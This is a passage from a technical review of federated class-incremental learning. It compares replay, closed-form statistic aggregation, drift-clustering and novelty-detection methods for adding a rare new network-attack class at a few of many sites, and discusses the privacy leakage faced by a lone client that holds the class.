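| Method | Five rounds per set | New set every round |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| TagFed | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| FedCBDR | 21.9 | 19.1 |
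| FedKACE | 26.6 | 21.0 |
| FedKACE without a server | 18.8 | 13.2 |
| One client alone, keeping all its data | 51.5 | 35.2 |

Sharing a model adds about eight points. On CIFAR-100, the elaborate method for choosing buffer examples adds less than one point over picking them at random from each class.

Tan and Liu call the last row "centralised", but each client in it trains a fresh model on its own data and shares nothing. These models do so well because every client receives all 500 training images of every class over the 100 rounds. In this setup, federation gives a client early access to classes it will receive later and helps it retain those it has already learned. It never supplies a class that the client would otherwise lack permanently, and the 990 sites without the new attack need that.

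### Which methods lose most

*HERO* (2026) compares ten methods on the same data streams. It separately controls how unevenly each task's data are spread over the clients and how much the clients' task orders differ. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 for seven of the methods.

| Method | Even data, same order | Uneven data, different orders | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLFC | 50.1 | 32.6 | 17.5 |
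| FedAvg | 37.4 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| FedCBDR | 53.9 | 39.7 | 14.2 |
| MFCL | 44.8 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| TagFed | 50.7 | 42.8 | 7.9 |
| LGA | 49.7 | 42.0 | 7.7 |
| TARGET | 32.8 | 25.4 | 7.4 |

GLFC still ranks third of the ten when all clients are on the same task, but it loses the most when they aren't. This is probably because its proxy server keeps the best model "of the last task", and clients on different tasks don't share a last task. LGA, a later method from Dong's group, loses less than half as much.

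Averaged over the methods, different orders alone lowered accuracy by 8.6 points and uneven data alone lowered it by 7.4. Different orders also caused more forgetting, but uneven data lowered accuracy more for the worst-off tenth of clients, by 11.4 points compared with 8.2 for different orders.

TARGET loses least in *HERO*, yet it lost most in the test of projected rehearsal. It had less to lose in *HERO*, where it scored below plain FedAvg even in the easy setting. *HERO* also gives every client some data from every task, which removes the shortage that hurt TARGET badly when combined with mixed orders. That can't be the whole explanation, because MFCL also relies on a generator and loses 13 points in *HERO*.

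TagFed's results differ even more. It sets parameters aside for each task and is the most accurate method in *HERO*'s hardest setting. In Tan and Liu's test, where it appears under the name TFCL, it is less accurate than FedAvg. That test has no tasks, so Tan and Liu gave TagFed the round number in place of a task number, and it treated 100 rounds as 100 tasks. A method that is excellent with task boundaries may be useless without them.

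### How few holders the tests allow

We can use each test's set-up to estimate how scarce a class is. For FedSpace, we assume that each client spends about a tenth of its time on each task.

| Test | Clients | Clients that ever get the class | Clients that have new data for it at one time | Rounds without a holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLFC, second task | 40 | about 22 | about 22 | almost none |
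| FedSpace, largest split | 500 | probably most | about 50 | 59% |
| Projected rehearsal, 40% | 20 | about 4 | 4 or fewer | at least 4% |
| Projected rehearsal, 20% | 20 | about 2 | 2 or fewer | at least 24% |
| FedKACE | 10 | all 10 | 0.5 on average | 60% |

In GLFC's test, a draw of ten clients misses all 22 holders only about once in 19,000 rounds, so its results tell us very little about a class with one or two holders. The FedSpace and FedKACE tests have about as many rounds that draw no holder as the earlier example of 1,000 sites with ten holders, but for a different reason. In these tests the class moves around the federation until most or all clients have had it, whereas in the earlier example the same ten sites hold the attack throughout.

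The test of projected rehearsal is the only one in which a class stays with a few clients permanently. PRO-MAX lost 3.4 points when the number of clients holding each class fell from about four to about two, which is encouraging. But every class in that test is equally scarce, so the test doesn't cover a rare new class competing with old classes that every client holds.

In class-incremental tests, fresh data for old classes usually stop when the next task begins. Across the 1,000 sites, ordinary traffic and the old attacks keep arriving, so sites that haven't seen the new class keep training the model on the old ones, which suppresses the new class. The tests therefore probably overstate how much forgetting the 1,000 sites would see, and understate dilution and suppression.

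The experiment with the weakened fourth task comes closer, because it makes one group of classes scarce and scores that group separately. Immediately after training on that group, the shared model recognised 36.5% of the group's images with TARGET, 47.4% with FedCBDR and 55.6% with PRO-MAX. But ten classes still arrive together, and clients stop getting fresh data for earlier classes as they move on to new ones.

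## Adding a class by summing statistics

Most class-incremental methods train the output layer by gradient descent, average the clients' results, and then try to repair the resulting damage. With a frozen backbone, the server can instead calculate the output layer from sums that each client sends once. Hendryx and colleagues' prototypes are a simple case. Later methods add a second sum that describes how the features vary together. *VAFL* (2026) lists three of them: Fed3R fits a classifier of this kind on frozen features, AFL needs only one round of communication, and AFCL extends the idea to classes that arrive later.

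### Two sums and one equation

Each client $k$ runs its examples through the backbone and stacks the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $X_k$. A second matrix, $Y_k$, has one column per class, with a 1 for the correct class of each example and 0 elsewhere. The server needs only two totals:

$$G = \sum_k X_k^\top X_k, \qquad C = \sum_k X_k^\top Y_k$$

$G$, the Gram matrix, records how strongly each pair of features occurs together. Column $c$ of $C$ is the sum of the feature vectors of class $c$, so dividing it by the number of examples gives the prototype. The classifier is then

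$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C$$

where column $c$ of $W$ holds the weights of the output row for class $c$. This is ridge regression. It minimises the squared difference between the scores $XW$ and the labels $Y$ over all examples, plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ on large weights. Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Spatial-Temporal Statistics Aggregation*, use the equations in this form for a method called STSA.

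The result does not depend on which client held the data or on the order in which the data arrived, because both totals are sums over individual examples. Moving an example to another client moves its term to a different partial sum but leaves the total unchanged.

*As an illustration*, take two features and $\lambda = 1$. Client A has 100 examples of an old class, all at (1, 0), and client B has four of a new class, all at (0.8, 0.6). The totals are

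$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 102.56 & 1.92 \\ 1.92 & 1.44 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 3.2 \\ 0 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the weights come to about (0.98, −0.77) for the old class and (0.01, 0.97) for the new one. On an input at (0.8, 0.6), the new class scores 0.59 and the old class 0.32, so the model recognises the new class.

Suppose instead that each client solves its own regression and the server averages the weights, as FedAvg does. Client B's model gives B's input a score of 0.80 for the new class, but B has only 4 of the 104 examples, so the averaged model gives that input 0.03 for the new class and 0.76 for the old one. The data, the loss and $\lambda$ are the same as before, so the new class is lost only because the server averages separate solutions instead of solving once for the total.

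Summing doesn't help with having few examples, however:

| New examples | Score of the new class | Score of the old class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

A model trained on one machine would have the same problem. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a single example would be enough, but the classifier would then rely heavily on that example's peculiarities. If ten of the 100 old examples also lay at (0.8, 0.6), four new ones would be misclassified at any value of $\lambda$.

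The server could count each example of the new class several times, which has the same effect as having more examples, so the new class would get the highest score. To do this, the server needs a separate Gram matrix for the new class. Clients already send one per class in a version of the method in *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (Turazza, Picone and Mamei, 2026), though for a different classifier.

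### Registering a class that no earlier client had

*AFCL* combines this calculation with the central register of classes described earlier:

1. When a client registers its classes, the server adds a column for each unknown one and sends back the numbering and the frozen backbone. An existing client with a new batch of data registers as if it were a new client.
2. The client solves one regression for the known classes and another for the unknown ones. It uploads both sets of weights and its matrix $R_k = X_k^\top X_k + \lambda I$.
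3. The server combines these with its running result. Because every client has added its own $\lambda I$, the server subtracts the surplus so that the penalty counts only once.

The client sends weights instead of its part of $C$, but multiplying $R_k$ by the weights recovers that part, $X_k^\top Y_k$. *AFCL* proves that the final classifier equals the one computed from pooled data.

When the server adds a column for a new class, every earlier example counts as a zero in that column. These examples are already included in $G$, so no client has to send them again. The 990 sites without the new attack therefore still lower its score, but only as much as their data would in centralised training, whereas FedAvg can lower it further.

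Those zeros are wrong if some sites had recorded the attack as ordinary traffic before anyone noticed it. A site that still has the examples could correct this by subtracting their feature vectors from the "ordinary" column of $C$ and adding them to the new one. The server can also merge two names for the same attack by adding their columns and solving again, without retraining.

A holder needs to report only once for all of its examples to count in full. In the earlier example, where the server draws 50 of 1,000 sites per round and ten have the attack, the first holder takes part after about 2.5 rounds on average. Under dilution alone, a parameter needed about 69 rounds to get halfway.

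### Why FedIAL replays old features

*Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method, FedIAL. The paper also proves that its method gives the same result as centralised training, but FedIAL fits each class's output row separately, with one weight for examples of that class and another for all other examples. Each class therefore has its own version of $G$, which is empty when the class is new. The new class's row is fitted only to current data, so it isn't trained to give low scores to examples of the old classes.

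To fill this gap, each client stores up to 500 feature vectors from earlier classes. A vector of 512 features takes about 2 KB, compared with 150 KB for the image. Before the clients compute their sums, the server tells each one how often to repeat its stored examples. If $b_{i,c}$ is the number that client $i$ has stored for old class $c$, and $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest new class across the participating clients, the quota is

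$$q_{i,c} = \left\lceil n_{\max}\,\frac{b_{i,c}}{\sum_j b_{j,c}} \right\rceil$$

Suppose the largest new class has 500 examples, and two clients have stored 10 and 40 examples of an old class. They supply 100 and 400, so the old class counts as much as the new one.

Rounding up upsets this balance when the new class is very rare. If 50 participating sites had stored examples of an old class, they would supply at least 50 between them, even if the new class had only four. Even perfect balance wouldn't be enough with a single new example in the illustration. Fitting the new row to that example and one old one would raise its score from 0.27 to 0.40, still below the old class's 0.58.

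Dopico-Castro and colleagues argue that the gap comes from missing data, not from how the classifier is computed. AFCL is a counterexample, because its shared $G$ retains the old evidence without storing any examples. FedIAL could do something similar. Every old example is a negative example for a new class and gets the same weight, so one unweighted Gram matrix would supply all of them. But it would not balance the old classes against one another, and that balancing may be the more useful part of the replay.

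### Results against gradient training

In both papers' experiments, new classes arrive during training, but in groups and with plenty of examples. AFCL's tests divide each dataset into five or ten tasks and each task among five clients. Half the classes appear in only one task. On CIFAR-100, AFCL reached 58.56% in all four combinations of task count and unevenness. The best gradient-based method, FedCBC, fell from 44.9% in the easiest combination to 27.3% in the hardest. AFCL finished ten tasks in about four minutes, whereas FedCBC took three and a half hours.

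FedIAL's tests use 30 clients, ten of which take part in each task. Each client receives 60% of a task's classes, so about 18 clients hold each class. The table shows final accuracy in percent after ten tasks.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Energy on CIFAR-100 (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-EWC | 25.0 | 17.8 | 369 |
| Fed-LwF | 37.9 | 31.1 | 272 |
| TARGET | 5.2 | 34.2 | 1,936 |
| LANDER | 28.7 | 11.9 | 2,152 |
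| STSA | 52.0 | 39.4 | 95 |
| Gradient descent on the frozen features | 48.7 | 45.8 | not given |
| FedIAL, each client balancing its own replay | 24.2 | 21.1 | not given |
| FedIAL | 57.5 | 53.3 | 125 |

The most informative comparison is with gradient descent on the same frozen features, which solving the equation beats by about nine points on CIFAR-100 and seven on TinyImageNet. This is much less than the gap to the methods that train the whole network. Coordinated replay matters more, since forgetting on CIFAR-100 rises from 14.0 to 72.2 points without it.

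FedIAL's accuracy hardly changes when a few clients hold most of each class's examples. It was 57.9% with an even split and 57.8% with the most uneven one, while Fed-LwF dropped from 41.8% to 27.5%. With 50 tasks of two classes each, which is closer to new attacks arriving one at a time, FedIAL still reached 57.6%. But the guarantee covers only data from clients that take part. If only one of the 30 clients held a class, a single draw of ten clients would miss it two times out of three.

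The large leads over gradient-based methods should be read with caution, because results for those methods vary greatly between papers. With five clients, five tasks and the most uneven split of CIFAR-100, *AFCL* reports 4.1% for a federated version of iCaRL. *FedRAN* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.4% for iCaRL with the same numbers of clients and tasks. The order of the classes differs, but that can hardly explain a gap of 52 points. FedRAN's own method, which also sums statistics, reached 67.3% in that test. Its 11-point lead over a well-tuned competitor is probably a better guide to the advantage of summing statistics than AFCL's 54-point lead.

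### Features chosen before the class existed

As with Hendryx and colleagues' prototypes, the frozen backbone limits which classes the classifier can separate. In the illustration, if the four new examples had the old class's features, (1, 0), they would score 0.04 for the new class and 0.95 for the old one. Collecting more of them would eventually make the classifier mistake the old class for the new one instead.

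With sums from a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, Turazza and colleagues' best classifier reached 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. FedAvg reached between 77.4% and 91.5% after 50 rounds, depending on how unevenly the data were split. On photographs of house numbers, the best result from sums was only 62.2%, against 78.8% to 92.1% for FedAvg. Features that distinguish animals and vehicles seem to be less useful for distinguishing digits.

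Guan and colleagues tested STSA with backbones trained in different ways. When they trained the backbone from scratch on the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 and then froze it, final accuracy on all 100 classes was 35.1%, compared with 76.7% for a network trained on all the data together. Starting with 50 classes raised accuracy to 59.4%. With a large pretrained network, which they adapted during the first task, STSA reached 89.9%, less than three percentage points below joint training with that network.

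One remedy is to let the backbone adapt a little before freezing it. Dopico-Castro and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They inserted small trainable layers, called adapters, into a pretrained network:

| Adapters | Final accuracy (%) | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 504 |
| Trained on the first task only | 72.0 | 588 |
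| Trained on every task | 72.2 | 2,400 |

Adapting once was almost as good as adapting continuously. But the later classes came in the same artistic styles as the first ones, and the network had already learned to recognise photographs of ImageNet's classes, so the test covered only familiar classes with an unfamiliar appearance. A new attack might depend on a timing pattern that the backbone never learned to detect from earlier traffic. A more relevant test would leave one known attack out of the backbone's training and then add it by summing its statistics.

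STSA and FedRAN also expand the features with a fixed random matrix, then set negative values to zero. This makes classes easier to separate with a linear classifier. In one of FedRAN's tests, it raised average accuracy from 87.7% to 94.0%. The expansion can't restore information that the backbone has discarded, and it makes $G$ much larger. With 10,000 features, each client would have to send about 400 MB per task.

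FedRAN reduces this by keeping only the strongest directions in $G$. In one test on CIFAR-100, this compression did not reduce accuracy. In another, accuracy rose as clients kept more directions, then levelled off. But a rare class may lie in the directions that the compression drops. If the server kept only the strongest direction in the illustration, the score of the new class with four examples would fall from 0.59 to 0.03. Keeping extra directions whenever the server registers a new class would reduce this risk.

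### What the sums reveal about a lone holder

*AFCL*'s claim that nobody can infer a client's inputs or labels from what it uploads is wrong for a new class. Registration already shows the server which client has the class, and multiplying the uploaded matrix by the weights recovers the sum of the client's feature vectors for that class. If the client has only one example, the sum is that example's feature vector. Guan and colleagues argue that sums conceal individual examples because clients typically have many, but clients are least likely to have many examples of a class that has just appeared.

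The STSA-E variant makes this worse. It reduces communication by estimating $G$ from how class sums differ between clients, instead of having clients send it. When there are few clients, each one splits its data into up to 50 subsets and sends a sum for each. A client with 50 examples of a new attack would then send its feature vectors almost one by one.

With secure aggregation, the server would see only the total of the clients' statistics. *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning* (2025) recommends this to hide each client's label counts, and it works well for classes that many clients hold. But if only one client has the new attack, every other client adds zero for that class, so the total the server sees is that client's own sum.

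*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi et al., 2025) addresses the same weakness in ordinary model updates. Its protocol reveals an entry of the total only if at least $t$ clients contributed a nonzero value. Applied to $C$, it would protect a lone holder by keeping its class out of the shared model. In the example of 1,000 sites, even $t = 2$ would mean waiting about 12 rounds on average for two holders to take part in the same round, instead of 2.5 rounds for one. The protocol also shows the server which entries each client contributed to, so the server would still learn which clients hold the class.

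Adding random noise has a similar drawback. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) uses differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. The guarantee covers a record's features but not its class. Noise can also protect $G$. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2026) tests attempts to rebuild tables of zeros and ones from their Gram matrices and finds that moderate noise almost always prevents complete recovery.

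For a new class, though, noise that would be harmless for an established class can easily exceed the signal. With 512 features and noise of standard deviation 1 in each, the noise vector typically has a length of about 23. If every feature vector has length 1, the sum of four examples has a length of at most 4, while the sum of 500 similar examples could have a length of several hundred.

It may be safer to reveal only the finished classifier. *HE-OFT* (2026) merges trained output layers under encryption, and when only one client holds a class, the row for that class comes from that client alone. Across 570 rows, those from lone holders were more similar to the closest example of their own class than to the closest example of another class by only 0.012 in cosine similarity, which was not enough to identify a class or a record. Those rows came from gradient training, so the result doesn't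 carry over directly to ridge regression, where anyone who knows $G$ and $\lambda$ can recover $C$ from the weights. With ridge regression, the server would have to keep $G$ encrypted too and solve the equation without seeing either sum.

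## Giving the first affected clients their own model

Most of the methods so far add a new class to a single model that every client uses. Another option is to leave that model alone and start a second one for the clients whose data have changed. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for changes that reach clients at different times.

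Their method, FedDrift, mainly addresses changes in the relation between inputs and labels. In one test with handwritten digits, some clients begin to label every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1. No single model can then be right for every client, as in Brännvall's test with shuffled labels. A new class creates no such conflict, since the same label for the new attack would be correct at the 990 sites without it and the ten that have it. One model could eventually serve them all, so a separate model makes sense only as a temporary measure.

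### From a higher loss to a new model

In FedDrift, data arrive in time steps, and each step contains many training rounds. At the start of step $\tau$, client $c$ tests every existing model $m$ on its new labelled data and records the loss $\ell_{c,m}^{(\tau)}$. It normally adopts the model with the lowest loss. It starts a new model of its own if even the best one does much worse than the best one did in the previous step:

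$$\min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(\tau)} > \min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(\tau-1)} + \delta$$

If another client has already gone through the same change, a suitable model exists and the client simply switches to it.

Several clients may start new models at once, and the server has to find out which of these belong together. It measures $L_{ij}$, the loss of model $i$ on a sample of the data used to train model $j$, and computes a distance:

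$$D(i,j) = \max(L_{ij}-L_{ii},\; L_{ji}-L_{jj},\; 0)$$

While any two models are closer than $\delta$, the server merges the closest pair by averaging their parameters, weighted by the amount of data each was trained on. It repeats this at every time step because two models of the same change may look different until they have trained longer.

For example, suppose the loss is the error rate and $\delta = 0.04$. Two new models each have an error rate of 5% on their own data, and 7% and 8% on each other's. Their distance is 0.03, which is below $\delta$, so the server merges them. The original model has an error rate of 5% on its own data but about 24% on data where two of the ten digits have swapped labels, so it stays separate.

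### Close to an oracle on swapped labels

Jothimurugesan and colleagues used ten clients in the digit experiments, all of which took part in every round and received 500 new examples per time step. They compared FedDrift with an oracle that is given the correct grouping of clients. FedDrift-Eager, a simpler version of FedDrift, gives one joint model to all clients that detect a change in the same step. The table shows accuracy in percent.

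| Method | Digits, two labellings | Digits, four labellings | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.4 | 83.0 | 58.6 |
| FedDrift-Eager | 95.5 | 90.7 | 61.8 |
| FedDrift | 95.5 | 93.8 | 64.8 |
| Oracle | 95.5 | 94.3 | true groups unknown |

With four labellings, none of the earlier methods tested beat FedAvg by more than 0.02 points. FedDrift-Eager did worse than FedDrift in this setting because two new labellings appeared in the same step and it trained one model on both. In one run of FedDrift, six clients changed labelling in step 3. Five started their own models, and the sixth did not detect the change. After step 5, the server had merged the new models into one per labelling.

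The scores on digits exclude the steps in which a client's data change, because no method has had a chance to adapt yet. With those steps included, FedDrift's score for four labellings falls to 85.4%, the oracle's to 85.8% and FedAvg's to 81.6%.

### The ranking reverses when the digits are new

An appendix describes a further test in which classes do arrive during training. The clients start with only the digits 0 and 1, and at different times they move on to 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 6 and 7. Adaptive-FedAvg trains a single model and adjusts the learning rate according to how much the updates vary.

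| Method | Accuracy without the steps of change (%) | Accuracy with them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.07 | 81.60 |
| Adaptive-FedAvg | 96.74 | 89.44 |
| FedDrift | 99.56 | 70.69 |
| Oracle | 99.65 | 70.75 |

FedDrift leads in the first column but trails far behind in the second, where even the oracle's perfect knowledge of the groups doesn't help. A model trained only on 0 and 1 gets every 2 wrong. The oracle's drop therefore implies that about 29% of all scores came from steps of change and that its accuracy in those steps was roughly zero. By the same calculation, FedAvg reached about 61% in those steps and Adaptive-FedAvg about 72%, because other clients had often already trained the shared model on the new digits.

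A site that has not yet encountered a new attack depends on this kind of help, so the second column is the one that matters for it.

The first column also makes separation look better than it would be for the attack. A client in this test has only two digits at a time, so each specialised model mostly has to tell two classes apart, while a site with the new attack has to distinguish it from ordinary traffic and 19 older attacks.

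### One site with a model to itself

Suppose the first of the 1,000 sites detects the attack and starts its own model. The shared model is safe from forgetting, because the site doesn't train it on the attack examples. FedDrift also lets the site keep training the shared model on its earlier data.

In the experiments, though, all new models had the same initial weights and learned only from data that arrived after the change. If the site has no recent examples of attack 7, its new model cannot recognise that attack. Starting from a copy of the shared model would help, although training the copy further on one site's data could still erase old classes from it. In the digit tests with four labellings, FedDrift's accuracy was lower than the oracle's in step 3, when clients were still training alone.

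A second affected site can adopt the attack model as soon as it finds that this model has the lower loss. FedDrift's main advantage for a new class is that the affected sites then pool their examples without the other sites diluting or suppressing them.

Merging the two models does not spread the new class to the other clients. The old model gets nearly every attack example wrong, so its extra error on the holders' data is roughly the attack's share of those data. With $\delta = 0.04$, the models stay separate while that share is above about 4%. Below that, the server may merge them, but ten holders with average amounts of data would have a weight of only 1%. The shared model would barely learn the attack, and the specialised model would disappear. The server would do better to copy the holders' output row into the shared model, if both models use the same backbone.

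The same threshold misses rare attacks. An attack that makes up 1% of a site's traffic raises the error rate by about one percentage point, too little to trigger a new model. The test also needs correct labels, so it misses an attack that the site records as ordinary traffic. Detection from features, covered in the next section, does not need correct labels.

In *Detection and Adaptation of Staggered Concept Drift in Federated Online Learning*, Forsman and Jakobson (2026) found similar limits with nine detectors that monitor prediction errors. Their system, inspired by FedDrift, was built for small devices such as onboard computers in trucks. When the correct answers changed sharply, the best detector caught all 55 changes in their most varied test, with one false alarm. When a circular boundary between two classes moved only slightly, seven of the nine caught at most one of 45 changes. The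 other two caught 13 and 19, typically after about 1,000 batches of data, and raised many false alarms.

A missed change also harms the group that the client should have left. In one run, two clients shared a model with about 87% accuracy. One of them changed undetected, and the next average of their models reached only 61%.

### Keeping the old data when only frequencies change

FedDrift's loss test doesn't show why a model has become worse. *FedDAA* distinguishes changes in the meaning of labels from changes in inputs or class frequencies. Each client computes the model's average output for every class in its data and sends these averages to the server as a matrix. The server groups similar matrices with k-means, choosing the number of groups that gives the clearest separation. If a client's matrices for the previous and current steps fall into different groups, the client treats its labels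 as having changed meaning and trains only on the current step's data. Otherwise, it also uses the previous step's data.

The tests combine shifted labels, rotated images and uneven class frequencies over six time steps. All classes are present in the federation from the start. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 42.5 | 35.2 | 27.2 |
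| FedDrift | 62.5 | 58.2 | 44.4 |
| FedDAA | 71.0 | 66.0 | 52.7 |
| Oracle | 72.3 | 66.6 | 53.0 |

FedDAA's advantage over FedDrift comes mostly from retaining accuracy on earlier data. At the end of the CIFAR-10 test, both methods were about 70% accurate on images with the current rotation. On upright images, which had last appeared in clients' data two steps earlier, FedDrift averaged 34% and FedDAA 64%. FedDrift probably keeps a model for upright images, but a client no longer uses it once its data changes.

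When a new class emerges, keeping the old data is the right choice, and FedDAA would probably do so. Its formula is undefined for a class that a client lacks. If the missing entries are set to zero and the outputs are probabilities, shifting all ten labels by one, as in the experiments, can move the matrix by a distance of up to $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, whereas filling in one new class moves it by at most 1. The client with the new class would therefore most likely stay in its old group and keep its old data. But it would then share a model with clients that lack the class, so dilution and suppression would return.

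### Regrouping clients by their labels

FedDrift requires a lot of communication and computation when there are many clients, because every client has to download and test all the models. *FIELDING* (Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses much less information. Each client reports the share of its data in each class, and the server compares two clients by adding up the differences between their shares. When a client's shares change, the server moves it to the nearest group. The server regroups all clients only if a group's centre has moved by more than a third of the average distance between centres.

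Clients report changes even when the server has not selected them for training. This would help with the attack, because in about 60% of rounds the server selects no client that holds it. On satellite images from 302 clients, regrouping every changed client gave 1.5 to 4 points higher accuracy in most rounds than regrouping only the changed clients selected for training.

FIELDING's final accuracy was higher than a single global model's by 5.9 points on the satellite images and by 1.9 and 3.4 points on two sets of street scenes. It reached the global model's final accuracy 1.16 to 2.23 times faster. In a smaller test with 50 clients, its final accuracy was 2.5 points higher than FedDrift's, and it reached FedDrift's final accuracy in about half the time.

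The largest gain, 17.9 to 26.1 points, came from a test with 5,078 clients in which each client received new labels every 50 rounds. These labels were new to the client but rarely new to the federation. Every client had at least ten of the 100 classes, so an average class appeared on more than 500 clients, about a fifth of which had it from the start.

FIELDING would be slow to give the first holders of an attack their own group. Suppose a group has 50 sites, the attack makes up half of a holder's current data, and the average distance between group centres is 0.9. The attack moves one holder by 1 but the group's centre by only 0.02. About 15 of the 50 sites would need to have the attack before the centre moved by the required 0.3. A rule that opens a group whenever a label first appears would respond sooner, but the first holder would again train alone.

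### Adding capacity inside a shared model

A compromise is to keep one model but let different parts of it specialise, as *Fisher-Routed Mixture of Experts for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* does with FedFMX. All inputs pass through a shared backbone and then through some of four "experts", each with its own layers and classifier. During training, FedFMX chooses experts for each example by weighing how much they could learn from it against how much old knowledge they might lose.

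To estimate the second quantity, FedFMX keeps a running average $F_k$ of the squared gradients in expert $k$'s classifier, an approximation of what statisticians call Fisher information. A high value means that earlier predictions depended strongly on that parameter. If $\tilde g_k$ is the new example's gradient, scaled to length 1, the cost of using the expert is

$$\Delta_c^{(k)} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j F_{k,j}\,\tilde g_{k,j}^{\,2}$$

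Suppose the gradient changes only one parameter. An expert with $F = 4$ for that parameter has a penalty of 2, while one with $F = 0.5$ has a penalty of 0.25, so a new class tends to go to the expert it would disturb less. A small network learns to predict these choices, because the true label is unavailable at test time.

The tests introduce new classes during training. With 100 clients and ten tasks on CIFAR-100, FedFMX reached 51.2% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for the best competitor, FedCBDR. Much of this lead comes from how FedFMX chooses experts, since a version that always used a single expert reached 46.4%. Adding experts improved accuracy at first, but having too many reduced it.

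FedFMX keeps the same four experts when a new class appears. Reserving one for a rare attack would be difficult because the loss function encourages even use of the experts. Ordinary traffic from the other sites would keep training all four and could lower the attack's score in each.

*Federated Concept-Based Models* uses models that predict through human-readable concepts and grow when a new client brings an unknown one. The server adds a module for the new concept and adjusts only the parts of the model that use the module's output. Clients without labels for the concept leave its module frozen, and the server averages the module only over clients that trained it, weighted by their amounts of data. If only one client trained the module, that client's version gets full weight, as the LDAP client's output row did under Class-Competence Aggregation. Every client receives the module, so clients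 with no labels for a concept can still predict it, which FedDrift's separate models do not allow.

The experiments start with a small group of clients and add others after 10 or 20 rounds, up to 20 clients in total. On one set of chest X-rays, a model with a fixed structure could predict only 34% of the concepts relevant to the diagnosis, while the growing model could predict all of them. A new attack class needs far fewer parameters than the 8% to 61% that changed in the efficiency tests. In the main network of the LDAP experiment, one output row has 65 of about 1.3 million parameters, or 0.005%.

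A module for the new attack would still have two weaknesses. Like the LDAP client's output row, it might raise false alarms for old attacks that the holder has no examples of. Its accuracy could also decline in the 60% of rounds without a holder, because the participating clients would keep training the shared backbone while the module stayed the same. Freezing the backbone between updates from holders would prevent this decline but slow learning for the other classes.

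## Noticing a new class that nobody has announced

The server can add a module or an output row for a new attack only after someone has noticed the attack. An ordinary classifier gives no warning because it assigns every input from a new class to a known one, as *Federated Continual Novel Class Learning* (2023) points out. FedDrift's loss test can detect these errors, but it needs correct labels. Out-of-distribution detection tries to do without labels by using the model's response to an input to decide whether it belongs to any known class.

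### A sudden rise in uncertainty

*Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* proposes TRPE, a method in which the server has no information about when new classes will arrive or how many there will be. In its tests, new classes arrive during training, in tasks that share no classes with earlier ones. TRPE keeps a large pretrained image network frozen. For each task, it trains an output layer and a prompt, a short list of vectors that adjusts the network's features.

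Each client runs its current data through the shared model and computes the average entropy $H$, the measure of uncertainty that Dong and colleagues used in GLFC. It reports a new task in round $r$ if

$$H_r - H_{r-1} \geq 0.9$$

GLFC's threshold was 1.2. Its successor in *No One Left Behind* (2023) uses the same kind of rule with a threshold of 0.9, which the researchers chose after plotting entropy on CIFAR-100. Entropy rose by more than 0.9 whenever the task changed, and generally by less between rounds of the same task.

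They then measured detection on the same dataset, with five tasks of 20 classes each and 100 runs per setting. The table shows how often clients detected the second task, in percent.

| New classes per client | All clients change together | Clients change at different times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 17 | 11 |
| 2 of 20 | 79 | 61 |
| 3 or more of 20 | 100 | 100 |

The detection rate for all later tasks was 100% in every setting. The misses occurred because clients with only one or two classes had trained the model poorly on the first task. Its predictions for those classes were already uncertain, so their entropy could rise only slightly.

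These are excellent results, but they don't include a rate of false alarms. The rule also shares GLFC's weakness when new classes arrive mixed with old ones, as in the streams that Tan and Liu study. In the earlier illustration, the lower threshold only reduces the share of new data needed for an alarm from 92% to 69%.

The rule would also miss slow growth. If an attack grew evenly from nothing to all of a site's traffic over ten rounds, the entropy would rise by only 0.13 per round. Comparing each round with a much earlier one would help. But in a federation whose only labels are "attack" and "ordinary", the rule could never fire, because the entropy of two classes is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

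### Counting the new classes

The server needs to know how many output rows to add. TRPE estimates this as follows.

1. Each client that has raised an alarm computes a prototype for every class in its new data, using the frozen network, and sends the prototypes to a proxy server.
2. The proxy server measures the distance between every pair of prototypes. It then tries a series of $U$ radii between the smallest distance and the largest:
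$$\eta_u = d_{\min} + \frac{u}{U}\,(d_{\max} - d_{\min}), \qquad u = 1, \dots, U$$
3. For each radius, it runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. A prototype with at least three prototypes within the radius, counting itself, starts a cluster. The cluster grows through any neighbours that are equally well surrounded. DBSCAN treats isolated prototypes as noise.
4. The largest number of clusters at any radius becomes the number of new classes.

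Trying many radii avoids having to guess how much prototypes of the same class differ between clients.

Suppose prototypes have only one feature. Three clients have prototypes of one new class at 0, 1 and 2, and three have prototypes of another at 10, 11 and 12. A seventh client has a prototype of a third class at 20. With a radius of 2, the server finds two clusters and treats the seventh client's prototype as noise. With a radius of 8, it joins all the prototypes into one cluster. No radius gives three clusters, so the server adds two rows for three classes.

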